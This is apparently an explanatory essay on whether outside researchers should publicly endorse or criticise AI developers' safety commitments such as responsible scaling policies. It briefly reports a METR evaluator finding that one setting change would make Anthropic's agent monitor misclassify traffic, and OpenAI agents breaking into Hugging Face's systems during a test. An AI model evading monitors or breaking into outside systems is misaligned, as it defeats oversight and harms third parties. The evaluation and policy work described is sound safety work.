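# Whether and how outside researchers should publicly endorse or criticise AI developers' safety commitments

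## The choice and the people who face it

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety commitments, which are statements of what they will and will not do to limit the risks of those models. Most commitments are voluntary, and a company can usually rewrite its own. Fairly few outside researchers know enough about AI risk to judge whether a commitment is any good, and many of them rely on the same companies for early access to models, for documents or for money. When a developer announces a new commitment, these researchers have to decide what, if anything, to say about it in public.

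Suppose a researcher has spent some weeks commenting on drafts of a developer's safety policy. The company did not pay her, and its staff took some of her suggestions and turned down others. The policy goes online next week, and someone at the company asks her for a public comment. ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), was in a similar position in September 2023. It had been advising several parties on responsible scaling policies, or RSPs, in which a developer states which model capabilities call for which protections and what it will do if the protections are not ready. Anthropic published its first RSP on 19 September. A week later the group posted *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which supported the idea with conditions.

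The researcher has four options. She can endorse the policy outright, or endorse it conditionally by tying her support to a named version and stating what would end her support. She can also criticise the policy, or stay silent by declining the request or not answering.

She doesn't have to choose one of these for the whole document. She might praise the testing schedule, object to a clause that releases the company from its promise when a competitor moves first, and not comment on the security section because she knows little about security. The blogger thezvi gave a mixed verdict of this kind in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* in November 2026. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily signed agreements with four credible outside groups, but wrote that the agreements did not meet what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier.

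### What a safety commitment contains

METR divided a good RSP into five parts and illustrated them with an example about biological weapons. The *limit* is the finding that would make it unsafe to continue with present protections, such as a test result showing that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. The *protections* are what the developer needs before it can handle such a model. In METR's example, users inside or outside the company must be unable to get the model to help with a weapon, and security must be strong enough that malicious actors cannot steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. *Evaluation* is the procedures the developer uses to find out promptly that it is nearing the limit.

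The *response* is what the developer does if it reaches the limit without the protections. In METR's example, a company that cannot prevent misuse does not deploy the model, even internally. A company that cannot secure the weights protects them as well as it can and develops no more models with that capability until its security is good enough. These promises are if-then commitments, since they take effect only when a stated condition is met. *Accountability* covers how staff and outsiders can tell whether the company is keeping to the policy, and how the company changes it.

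METR also suggested an escape clause because it worried that cautious companies would slow down while incautious ones pressed on. The clause would, in some scenarios, let a developer keep scaling despite its commitment if it believes that other companies' progress poses unacceptable risks and it has exhausted other means of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer should then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe.

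Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the same parts in a different arrangement. Anthropic lists capability thresholds in a table, such as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. For each threshold, the table gives what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do, and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Most of the protections in those recommendations call for a strong argument that the risk is under control, whereas earlier versions of the policy had fixed lists of controls. For evaluation and accountability, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and requires outside review when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that matters to judging the risk.

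What Anthropic will do now depends partly on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can already make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not a delay. A separate roadmap lists what the company calls public goals rather than hard commitments. A researcher who tells a reporter that she supports "the policy" is therefore endorsing promises of very different firmness, and the reporter can't tell which she had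 in mind.

### How close the researcher stands

Access means what a developer lets outsiders see or use, such as unreleased models, internal documents, training records and staff. It ranges from almost none to nearly as much as an employee has, and what a researcher can lose by speaking publicly depends on how much access they have.

Someone who reads only the public documents has no contract to breach and no invitation to lose, though she may hope for one. Her problem is that she knows less than insiders do. The developer may have redacted the paragraph that would have changed her mind, and if she gets a fact wrong that insiders know, her reputation suffers.

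The unpaid adviser sees drafts and hears about plans early. She may have signed nothing, but she stands to lose the next invitation and whatever influence came with it. She may also find it harder to judge a text that contains her own sentences. Some advisers review documents more formally. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it non-public internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

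Model testers work directly with AI systems. Most belong to a third-party evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, which is an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. They have typically used an API, a remote connection for sending the model tasks and reading the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the model's written reasoning. In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, so a tester's silence may not be voluntary.

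Testers mainly stand to lose access to the next model, and they have little to bargain with. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before release but got four. According to the standard SecureBio was reporting against, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR takes no payment from the companies, but it has disclosed that working with unreleased models and getting some free computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

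A paid contractor has revenue at stake as well. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever their results, and some decline. The sums can be much larger when the evaluator is a big company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A critical report by a firm in that position could put income unrelated to evaluation at risk. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

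Embedded evaluators are the outsiders closest to a developer, working inside it for a period with some of the access an employee has. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) sets the standard at access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. It dates the first such assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting would cause the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, making monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

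An embedded evaluator who falls out with the developer loses that inside view, which may have taken months to negotiate. She may also have agreed in advance not to join a competitor for a period after she leaves. Charnock and colleagues discuss these cooling-off periods, and OpenAI lists them among its protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The term "embedded" covers a wide range of access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes staff working on site for six weeks, and Transluce cautions that their access is not comparable to an employee's.

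An outside evaluator with a narrow testing contract can have less freedom to publish than one who works inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing for its evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, who have the least access, need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without it, subject to redactions that they may dispute publicly.

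Some ties between outside researchers and AI companies are informal. METR disclosed in one of its reports that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some of the people involved in the work had close personal relationships with company employees. One estimate given to NPR put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, thought such overlaps were probably unavoidable, because people with the right expertise will have crossed paths. A researcher who harshly criticises a company in public may therefore be criticising a friend.

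### Who is listening

Hardly anyone who hears about a safety commitment can check it, because much of the evidence is inside the company and some of it has to stay there. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows this information to evaluators and has them report evidence and conclusions. In its RSP, Anthropic wrote that it wants the public and its own staff to take outside reviewers' conclusions seriously.

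When OpenAI announced a new AI safety program in November 2026, people with no access of their own could only decide whom to trust. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, spoke of "deep access" for the outside assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had "very narrow scopes". Boise State Public Radio reported both remarks in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

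A developer that wins over such listeners gains legitimacy, meaning that staff, recruits, investors, officials or the public believe its conduct is acceptable and needs no further check. Outsiders can lend legitimacy without meaning to. After METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, enough people took it for an auditor that it published a correction. METR had claimed no oversight role, but some people had evidently inferred one from its involvement. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to report its findings to anyone outside the companies and no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release. It had also never had access to the final version of GPT-4.

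The audiences for a public comment differ in what they know and in what they will do with it. The public mostly sees just a headline, while the company's own staff may know more than the researcher does. Anthropic, for example, promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with staff who hold regular clearance. Staff may use the researcher's comment in an internal argument or in deciding whether to stay. Recruits can't see those reports and are deciding whether to join. Competitors may read praise as a guide to how much is enough. Officials look for something they can copy or require, and by the autumn of 2023 METR could already cite a California state senator and a British secretary of state who had talked about responsible scaling. Investors have to ask what a promised pause would cost, and what an accident would. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform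 for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These people may each read the same sentence differently. In 2023 METR wrote that wide adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with "business as usual". An employee could take that as encouragement to make the company's policy stricter, and a recruit could take it as a reason to accept a job. An official could take it as grounds for writing RSPs into law, or for leaving safety to the companies. On 26 October 2023, a month after publication, METR edited the passage because readers feared that people would think it presented RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause.

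The main events, in order:

- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its first RSP, and ARC Evals backs the idea with conditions.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic's RSP 3.0 takes effect.
- **September 2026:** The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to admit embedded evaluators.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR.
- **November 2026:** OpenAI announces assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

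## The case for conditional public endorsement

Within six weeks of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), there was a small literature on the idea on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. elifland (2023) listed the main posts in *Responsible Scaling Policies*. Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky (in *We're Not Ready*) and Evan Hubinger argued for RSPs, while Siméon Campos called them "risk management done wrong". The three supporters and METR explained at length why someone might publicly back a commitment they think falls short.

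All three had helped to develop RSPs. METR credited Christiano, an alignment researcher, with much of the intellectual content of its version, and Karnofsky with help on framing and language. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy, so he was not an outside researcher. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, began his post by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Readers can check these people's arguments without trusting them, but must rely mostly on their judgement when it comes to their estimates.

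### From praise to regulation

None of the four posts fully explains how an endorsement might reduce risk, though Hubinger's comes close. Together, they describe a process that starts with praise for the first company to commit. Other companies then copy the policy, outsiders judge the copies against published criteria and hold each company to what it wrote, and regulators eventually adopt a practice that companies have already tried.

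The praise matters because publishing an RSP exposes a company to attack. Critics can quote the conditions under which the company said it would stop, but they have nothing to quote from a competitor with no policy. In a comment on Christiano's post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), someone who had helped draft the testing methods in Anthropic's policy worried that critics might accidentally create an incentive for companies "to say and do as little as possible about safety". The commenter suggested that anyone who criticises one company's RSP should also name the prominent companies that have none, and say that having no policy is worse.

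In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger also argued for backing the policies early because using political influence can build more of it. He cited research on American presidents, whose successes in Congress tend to bring further successes. On this view, helping a modest policy through does not use up the only chance of a strong one. He also thought RSPs might "live or die right now based on public support".

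When Hubinger wrote, only Anthropic had published a responsible scaling policy (RSP). He had heard encouraging signals from other companies and thought they might follow under enough pressure. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. RSPs are easier for other companies to adopt because the strictest conditions apply only to future, more powerful models, and Hubinger expected companies to give up possible future value more readily than value they already have. A company that doubts its models will ever become dangerous can adopt an RSP expecting to give up little.

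The endorsers published criteria because copying a policy is only useful if people can tell good copies from bad ones. METR used its five parts as criteria. Hubinger wanted tests that fine-tune a model, which means training it further to bring out what it can do, and evidence that the company would run the tests properly, such as a promise to use an external auditor. Developers could test whether a model was able to do something dangerous if it tried, but nobody yet had a reliable test of when a model would try. He thought an honest policy should include an explicit placeholder for that test, covering models capable of taking over, and that developers should fill it in when the science allowed.

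The commenter who had worked on Anthropic's tests cared about finer details, such as counting a model as passing a task even if it succeeds only 10% of the time, and spending about $1,000 of computing power on each task. These settings determine whether a danger threshold triggers early or late, and a journalist reading the policy probably wouldn't ask about them. This is a good argument for having well-informed people close to the drafting.

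Outsiders can argue with a safety commitment once its text is public. Christiano thought RSPs moved developers from vaguely assuring people that they would be safe to stating what they would do, and that the vagueness had made scrutiny harder. He said he was excited to see criticism of the concrete ways RSPs fail to manage risk. Such criticism could push companies to do better and show policymakers that the law had to be stricter than the companies' own policies. He asked only that critics keep in mind his view that having an RSP is significantly better than having none.

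The last stage is government regulation. METR described RSPs as "practice" for rules based on testing. Companies would learn which tests to run, how often to run them and which protections each result requires, and regulators could hire the people who had done this work. Hubinger added that governments are good at handling cases where 80% of an industry has adopted a standard and the rest goes ahead without it. Some of this did happen. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, policies of this type served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. It is harder to say whether the endorsements of 2023 had much to do with that.

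### What the endorsers held back

Christiano was the most specific about what he praised. Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set protections for each. He approved of the concrete test results that would move a model into ASL-3, and thought the chance that this threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe was well over 90%. He also liked the stated goal of securing ASL-3 models so that criminals would be unlikely to steal their weights and even a state could not do so cheaply. The policy also required Anthropic to define ASL-4, and get its board's approval for the definition, before training models beyond ASL-3.

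He then listed what he wanted improved. He called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary". As far as he knew, nobody had worked out the audits that would let outsiders trust Anthropic's security. Anthropic could change the policy by publishing the change and getting its board to approve it. He thought this was much better than nothing but no replacement for independent oversight. In the comments, he said he would vote for a lower threshold, or for stricter protections on any system bigger than Meta's language model LLaMA.

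He wrote that some companies would never adopt voluntary policies, that oversight of those that did would probably be inadequate, and that the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to volunteer. He expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have "significant reservations" about them if he came to think they made it less likely.

He also thought that a pause could reduce risk further if it was global, lasting and enforced, and covered the production of some computing hardware as well as AI development. But the world was not united behind such a pause, and he did not want it to be the only option. He was much more doubtful about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because hardware would keep accumulating, letting development catch up faster afterwards, and some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules. Even so,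 he thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be requiring protections that would often cause temporary pauses in practice.

Karnofsky went further in supporting a pause but was less sure about policy. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. He wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. But he worried that campaigning might produce only a partial pause. A ban on large training runs could leave other kinds of progress untouched, and development might race ahead when the ban ended. He would probably have welcomed an American moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support, but not one made by executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn.

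He backed RSPs because people who disagreed with him about the danger could back them too. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can still agree that certain test results would justify stopping, without agreeing that nothing else would. He wrote that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than the rules companies impose on themselves. He spoke up partly because he was not campaigning for a pause and feared that people would take his silence for opposition to one.

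Hubinger, the insider, was the most dismissive of campaigns for a pause, which he called "nebulous". He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and could ask companies to write that condition into an RSP. But he presented his route from company policy to safe AI as one of several stories of success, not as what he expected by default, and he was very worried that it could fail at any step.

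### The tenfold estimate

Christiano makes the boldest claim in these posts. He estimates that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. Even with that reduction, he wrote, people could reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not being "responsible", and he conceded that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name.

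One commenter called the figure "wild". In the commenter's view, the outcome depends largely on how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, and a few years of delay would not change that much. Even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. (The commenter withdrew the treaty forecast in March 2026.)

Christiano's reply shows that he meant "very good" to be a demanding standard. If alignment turned out to be extremely hard, such a policy would require a pause much longer than a few years. He was "absolutely imagining" international coordination to regulate AI, with export controls against countries that stayed out. The tests had to return "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases where things really were unsafe, but they did not have to prove that any system was safe.

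The reduction in risk depends heavily on how often warnings lead to an effective stop. If the tests catch 90% of the dangerous cases and every warning leads to an effective stop, a tenth of the risk remains, which is the tenfold reduction. If only half of the warnings do, the tests avert 45% of the risk and the reduction is a factor of 1.8. Christiano said his main concern was whether developers would adopt good policies and implement them effectively.

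Another participant argued that regulation in other fields has had large effects, citing Wikipedia figures that show fatal workplace accidents are about 17 times rarer in the Netherlands than in the United States. The sceptic accepted the point about regulation but raised their estimate only from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. Neither side had data on AI that could settle the disagreement. Another commenter noted that Christiano had elsewhere given a 15% probability to humanity going badly wrong in some other way during rapid technological change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano answered that he did not think an RSP could address those risks, so the tenfold figure doesn't cover them.

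The estimate is therefore about a worldwide regulatory regime built on the same logic as an RSP. Christiano said of Anthropic's published policy only that it was a significant step in the right direction and that policies like it "meaningfully reduce risk". A company or journalist could quote the tenfold figure accurately next to Anthropic's name, and most readers would wrongly conclude that he had applied it to Anthropic's policy.

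### How METR rewrote its endorsement

METR's post shows what happens to reservations in practice, because both versions of it survive. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR revised it a month later after readers complained about how it treated regulation and pauses. The main changes to its opening were these:

| Subject | September wording | October wording |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | RSPs are "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes | Wide adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce risk relative to "business as usual" |
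| Voluntary promises | No statement that they fall short | They will be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" |
| Regulation | RSPs provide a testbed for future regulation | The same, plus a statement that RSPs are no substitute for regulation, "now or in the future" |
| Relation to calls for a moratorium | "A pragmatic middle ground" | "Broad appeal" |
| Reliance on tests | RSPs commit companies to measurement and observation | The approach works "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" |
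| What adopting an RSP signals | That the developer "will in fact identify" when scaling is too dangerous | Ideally, something about the developer's "likelihood of identifying" it |

METR was already open about its support for regulation in September. The opening said that testing rules could eventually include outside audits and regulation, with voluntary policies as a place to try things out. But this came last in a list of reasons to like RSPs, so it looked like one more advantage. The October version says in its second paragraph that voluntary commitments will not be enough, so even readers who stop there will see it.

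The caveat that conditional pauses are no substitute for an immediate global one appears in the revised post only in a footnote explaining the edit. The footnote adds that opinions on pauses and regulation vary within METR, and refers readers to the personal views of Christiano and of Beth Barnes, who led it. An official who read only the main text would learn METR's position on regulation but could easily miss that some of the people behind RSPs thought a good enough global pause would be better.

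The correction also failed to reach every copy of the post. Two discussion forums kept its opening in the September wording, so readers there still saw the phrase "pragmatic middle ground" and the confident sentence about what an RSP signals. Beneath Christiano's post, a commenter argued that one could say both that a good enough pause would solve the problem and that some other policy was more likely to work in practice. Another replied that this was a lot of nuance to convey to the general public. Someone responded with a narrower proposal, which might have helped, to put the statement about a pause in METR's post, every RSP and proposals for regulation, so that everyone with influence on policy would know it.

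Even the revised post is only partly a conditional endorsement. In it, METR supports RSPs that contain all five of its components, and warns that the science of testing is very new and might never give reliable early warnings without constant false alarms. But METR didn't assess Anthropic's policy, the only RSP that existed. That policy was a week old in September, and METR mentioned the company's announcement only in a footnote, as one example of people discussing the idea. METR also didn't say what would make it withdraw its support. Christiano did better on both counts, since he assessed a named document and said what would give him second thoughts.

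### A compromise with whom?

Karnofsky's post used a phrase similar to the one METR dropped, calling RSPs "a robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. One reader objected that both phrases presupposed that compromise was the right way forward. If someone wants to kill you, the reader wrote, you don't negotiate over how many limbs he may take. The reader thought this extreme comparison was not far off, given that Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a massive catastrophe or human extinction from this technology at 10% to 25%.

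Karnofsky replied that the posts did not take this for granted. They presented compromise as a point in favour of RSPs, because it can unite more people, but not as a decisive one. Another critic complained that the compromise accommodated people who were less worried than Karnofsky but left out those who were more worried. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant the less worried, and said that compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress as things stood.

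That is a defensible political judgement, but it makes "robustly good" hard to justify. Many of the people most worried about AI had just said they did not accept the deal.

The more important dispute was whether an inadequate policy is an improvement at all. Karnofsky said it felt "icky" to fight something better than the status quo merely because people might mistakenly think it was enough. The reader who had objected to the phrases answered that an RSP is not an improvement if people do make that mistake. Companies have more reason to record a pass on a safety test than to make sure their systems are safe, and a pass could make a dangerous model look harmless.

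Karnofsky tried to address this risk by considering two scenarios. If politicians strongly support regulation that goes beyond what companies want, he argued, they will treat the companies' policies as a minimum. If they don't, getting conditional pauses into an industry standard is a major gain. But the amount of political support may itself depend on what respected researchers say. A commenter on Hubinger's post made this point about METR and Anthropic, arguing that the odds of a moratorium or a licensing system were "not independent of our actions" and that the more such groups called these measures unrealistic, the less realistic they became. Karnofsky's scenarios leave out the possibility that praise for RSPs could affect how much support regulation gets. This is the weakest part of the case for endorsement, and adding a caveat about the need for regulation fixes it only if the caveat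 reaches the people who decide whether to regulate.

### What embarrassment can do

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, led the rewriting of its RSP for version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released in February 2026. He wrote at the time that the original aims of the first policies had never required ironclad commitments. It was enough, he wrote, that a company would find it embarrassing to fall short of a standard it had publicly tied to safe development. He added that a substantial voluntary pause had not been a core goal.

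The texts of 2023 partly support this account, though it also suited the company's new position. Karnofsky had looked forward in his own post to a consensus that would lead to regulation, and METR had suggested an escape clause from the start. But at least part of the case in 2023 depended on companies actually stopping. GovAI notes that the first RSP committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, and Christiano had counted a higher probability of a pause among the benefits of such policies.

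Much of the mechanism behind conditional endorsement works even if a company's promises aren't binding. The company receives praise when it publishes its safety policy, before it has kept any of its promises, and competitors can copy the policy even if it isn't binding. Outsiders can write their criteria without a promise from the company. Regulators need experience with tests and protections, which a company can provide even if it later withdraws its promise to pause.

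Holding a company to its text is different, because there it matters how hard it is to comply. Karnofsky gave an example where embarrassment seems to have been enough to secure compliance. Anthropic's RSP required it to make its models resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, for uses such as making biological weapons. Staff had to build filters into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the RSP, though he was unsure that it had been worth all the effort. He was judging his own employer, but it is plausible that a public commitment helped, because many busy teams had to cooperate and it gave them a common goal.

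A long pause would be a far greater sacrifice than that, and critics in 2023 doubted that the policy would ever force one. One of them argued that the security conditions for ASL-3 were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, and he could not picture the company wanting to continue and being unable to. A defender of the policy conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause, but still saw value in Anthropic's promise to have the security in place before it had the more dangerous model.

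The most ambitious hopes for RSPs depended on the pause. Near the end of Hubinger's scenario, companies can't train more powerful models until they understand how their current ones work, but by then governments have made the tests mandatory. Christiano's tenfold reduction also assumed international regulation. Until such laws exist, a researcher can fairly praise an RSP for getting a company to prepare and for giving outsiders something definite to check, but she has much less basis for telling the public that the company will pause.

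## The case for public criticism

The people who endorsed responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023 had conceded that the policies were not enough. The critics thought the endorsers should have made this admission prominent. Officials were deciding that autumn what to do about AI, and the critics thought a researcher who knew a policy was inadequate should tell them so before they based a law on it.

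Siméon Campos made the fullest version of this argument a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he compared RSPs with the methods of other dangerous industries. He had spent several months studying those industries' standards, mainly in nuclear power, and about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies.

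### Measuring RSPs against ISO 31000

For Campos, managing a risk means showing that it is below a level somebody has declared acceptable, so a developer that doesn't know how large a risk is has not managed it. Engineers can show that a nuclear plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe because they understand how reactors work and fail. Nobody could show the same for GPT-5, which was then OpenAI's next big model. Under an RSP, by contrast, the developer continues unless a test finds a danger. A defender of RSPs replied that making a company test for danger before each step already puts the burden of proof on it, and that people should argue about the quality of the tests.

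Campos set the short description of a good RSP by ARC Evals, now METR, beside ISO 31000, the general risk-management guideline of the International Organization for Standardization:

| Part of an RSP | Nearest step in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Decide how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure likelihood and consequences | An accepted probability of harm, without which nobody can say why a model that passes the tests is safe enough |
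| Protections and evaluation | Analyse sources of risk, scenarios and controls, then compare the result with the accepted level | A systematic search for risks, including those that arise when capabilities combine |
| Response | Reduce the risk, or give up the activity | Grounds for believing that the listed protections are enough |
| Accountability | Monitor, review and report | Early reports to the people at risk: Anthropic proposed to report after deployment |

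He complained that RSPs left out steps that even ISO 31000 includes. He did not think that standard was good enough for AI, and wrote that risk managers in the medical-device industry considered such standards extremely weak.

Campos ranked the lack of numbers as the worst failure. Anthropic's first RSP called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world, which Campos pointed out could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If such a model did escape, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had just been unlucky. He had a similar objection to ARC Evals' example of a biological threshold, a model that lets most people with a life-sciences degree do about as well at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. Without an accepted level of risk, he saw no way to judge whether a model that did this for only a tenth of them would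 be acceptable.

He next criticised the lack of any process for finding risks that nobody had thought of, noting that the engineers at Chernobyl had not believed their accident was possible. He also informally asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, and reported several answers above 1% and as high as 5%. He did not say how many people he asked or give their reasoning, so the poll shows little more than that some informed people were alarmed.

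Third, Campos criticised what he called the "white knight clause", an escape clause that ARC Evals had suggested for companies with less careful competitors. He asked which company would ever see itself as the careless one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could each say that the world needed them at the frontier to solve alignment, and Meta could say that it was preventing a concentration of power. A company invoking the clause would have to tell the authorities, but he doubted that a government passive enough to need such a company's help would then stop it. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

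The demand for numbers is the most doubtful part of the critique. American regulators require reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, and engineers can calculate that estimate from the failure rates of known parts. AI models have no comparable parts, so a figure from forecasters could look more exact than it is. Campos anticipated this objection, replying that nuclear assessors had also started with little data and improved with practice. But even someone who distrusts the figures can accept the narrower demand that a company say what it means by "unlikely".

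He also proposed a way to check the existing policies. An independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with no conflict of interest. The panel would estimate how likely each of five named countries was to steal an ASL-3 model within a year, and what might follow. It would also estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident happening before the tests for the next level gave a warning. The panel would publish its method but could keep the more sensitive answers private.

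### The objection to "responsible scaling"

Campos thought the name "responsible scaling policy" was itself harmful. In his view, "scaling" implies that the company has decided to scale before running the test, and "responsible" suggests to officials that doing so will be safe. He wrote that if a system carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the adequate name would be "catastrophic scaling". He wanted companies to call these documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments". OpenAI had avoided the usual name for a different reason, calling its own plan a Risk-Informed Development Policy because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale.

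Campos also drafted a disclaimer for the top of every RSP. In it, the company would describe its promises as "voluntary commitments taken unilaterally" during a race. The company would say that it thinks these commitments improve safety but cannot show that they are sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as policy. It would then refer regulators to a separate document setting out measures it does consider sufficient. He suggested that companies promise to follow those stricter measures if every other large developer did the same, with reliable enforcement and government permission under competition law.

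Campos also wanted ARC Evals' post to open with something like Holden Karnofsky's statement that he would pause AI if it were up to him. ARC Evals edited the post the day after the critique appeared, but the edit did not go that far.

### How criticism could reduce risk

ARC Evals had described a framework that could be ambitious, and Campos worried that companies could publish weak policies under the same name. Defenders could then answer criticism of a weak policy by pointing to what the framework allowed. He thought officials would struggle to tell the versions apart and would probably choose the weaker one because it seemed to require no sacrifice. Criticism of a named document makes this defence harder, since it ties the discussion to what the company promised. It also gives outsiders a standard that the company did not write. Someone who has read Campos as well as Anthropic's policy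 can ask how much risk the rules permit, in addition to whether Anthropic is following them.

Employees can use criticism as well, because it is easier to argue for a stricter policy at work if a credible outsider has already done so in public. In 2025 Mikhail Samin addressed a long attack on Anthropic largely to its staff, arguing that the company would remain untrustworthy unless its governance changed. He suggested questions for them to ask the leadership and themselves, including what evidence would make them leave. Citing unnamed sources, he reported that internal pressure had already softened Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Readers cannot check that claim, but Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had himself asked outsiders to "keep up the pressure on us".

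The critics also hoped to keep room for better laws. Campos thought regulators should adopt the useful work in RSPs on tests and protections but base the law itself on conventional risk management. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had a related aim in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* (2025). He wrote that he did not particularly care about the security promise at issue, but about whether Anthropic's RSP meant anything at all. If it did not, he wanted people to know so that they would work on oversight that does not rely on companies policing themselves.

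### None adequate, some better

A critic who considers every policy inadequate can still say which is best. For the 2023 summit, the British government asked seven companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, reviewed all the responses except that of Inflection, a late addition. He thought none was close to adequate but some were "importantly better than others". He ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, mainly because it seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 models more seriously. DeepMind and Microsoft came well behind those two, Amazon further back, and Meta last.

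Soares thought it was good for companies to write down when they would pause, but he considered their default backwards. He wanted them to promise not to scale further unless stated conditions made it necessary. He added that governments needed things no company policy could supply. He wanted independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each company, and a plan for when the leading companies find that they cannot safely continue and smaller groups are close behind them.

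Before the ranking was published, Matthew Gray, who had read the documents more closely, persuaded him to move DeepMind above Microsoft, partly because DeepMind had mentioned bioweapons while Microsoft had not mentioned catastrophe at all. Gray himself rated OpenAI about level with Anthropic, but he warned that the documents alone revealed little. He could not say, for example, whether it mattered that one company offered at most $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another $20,000. He thought people would have to look at the companies' track records to judge them.

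### Text, compliance and trustworthiness

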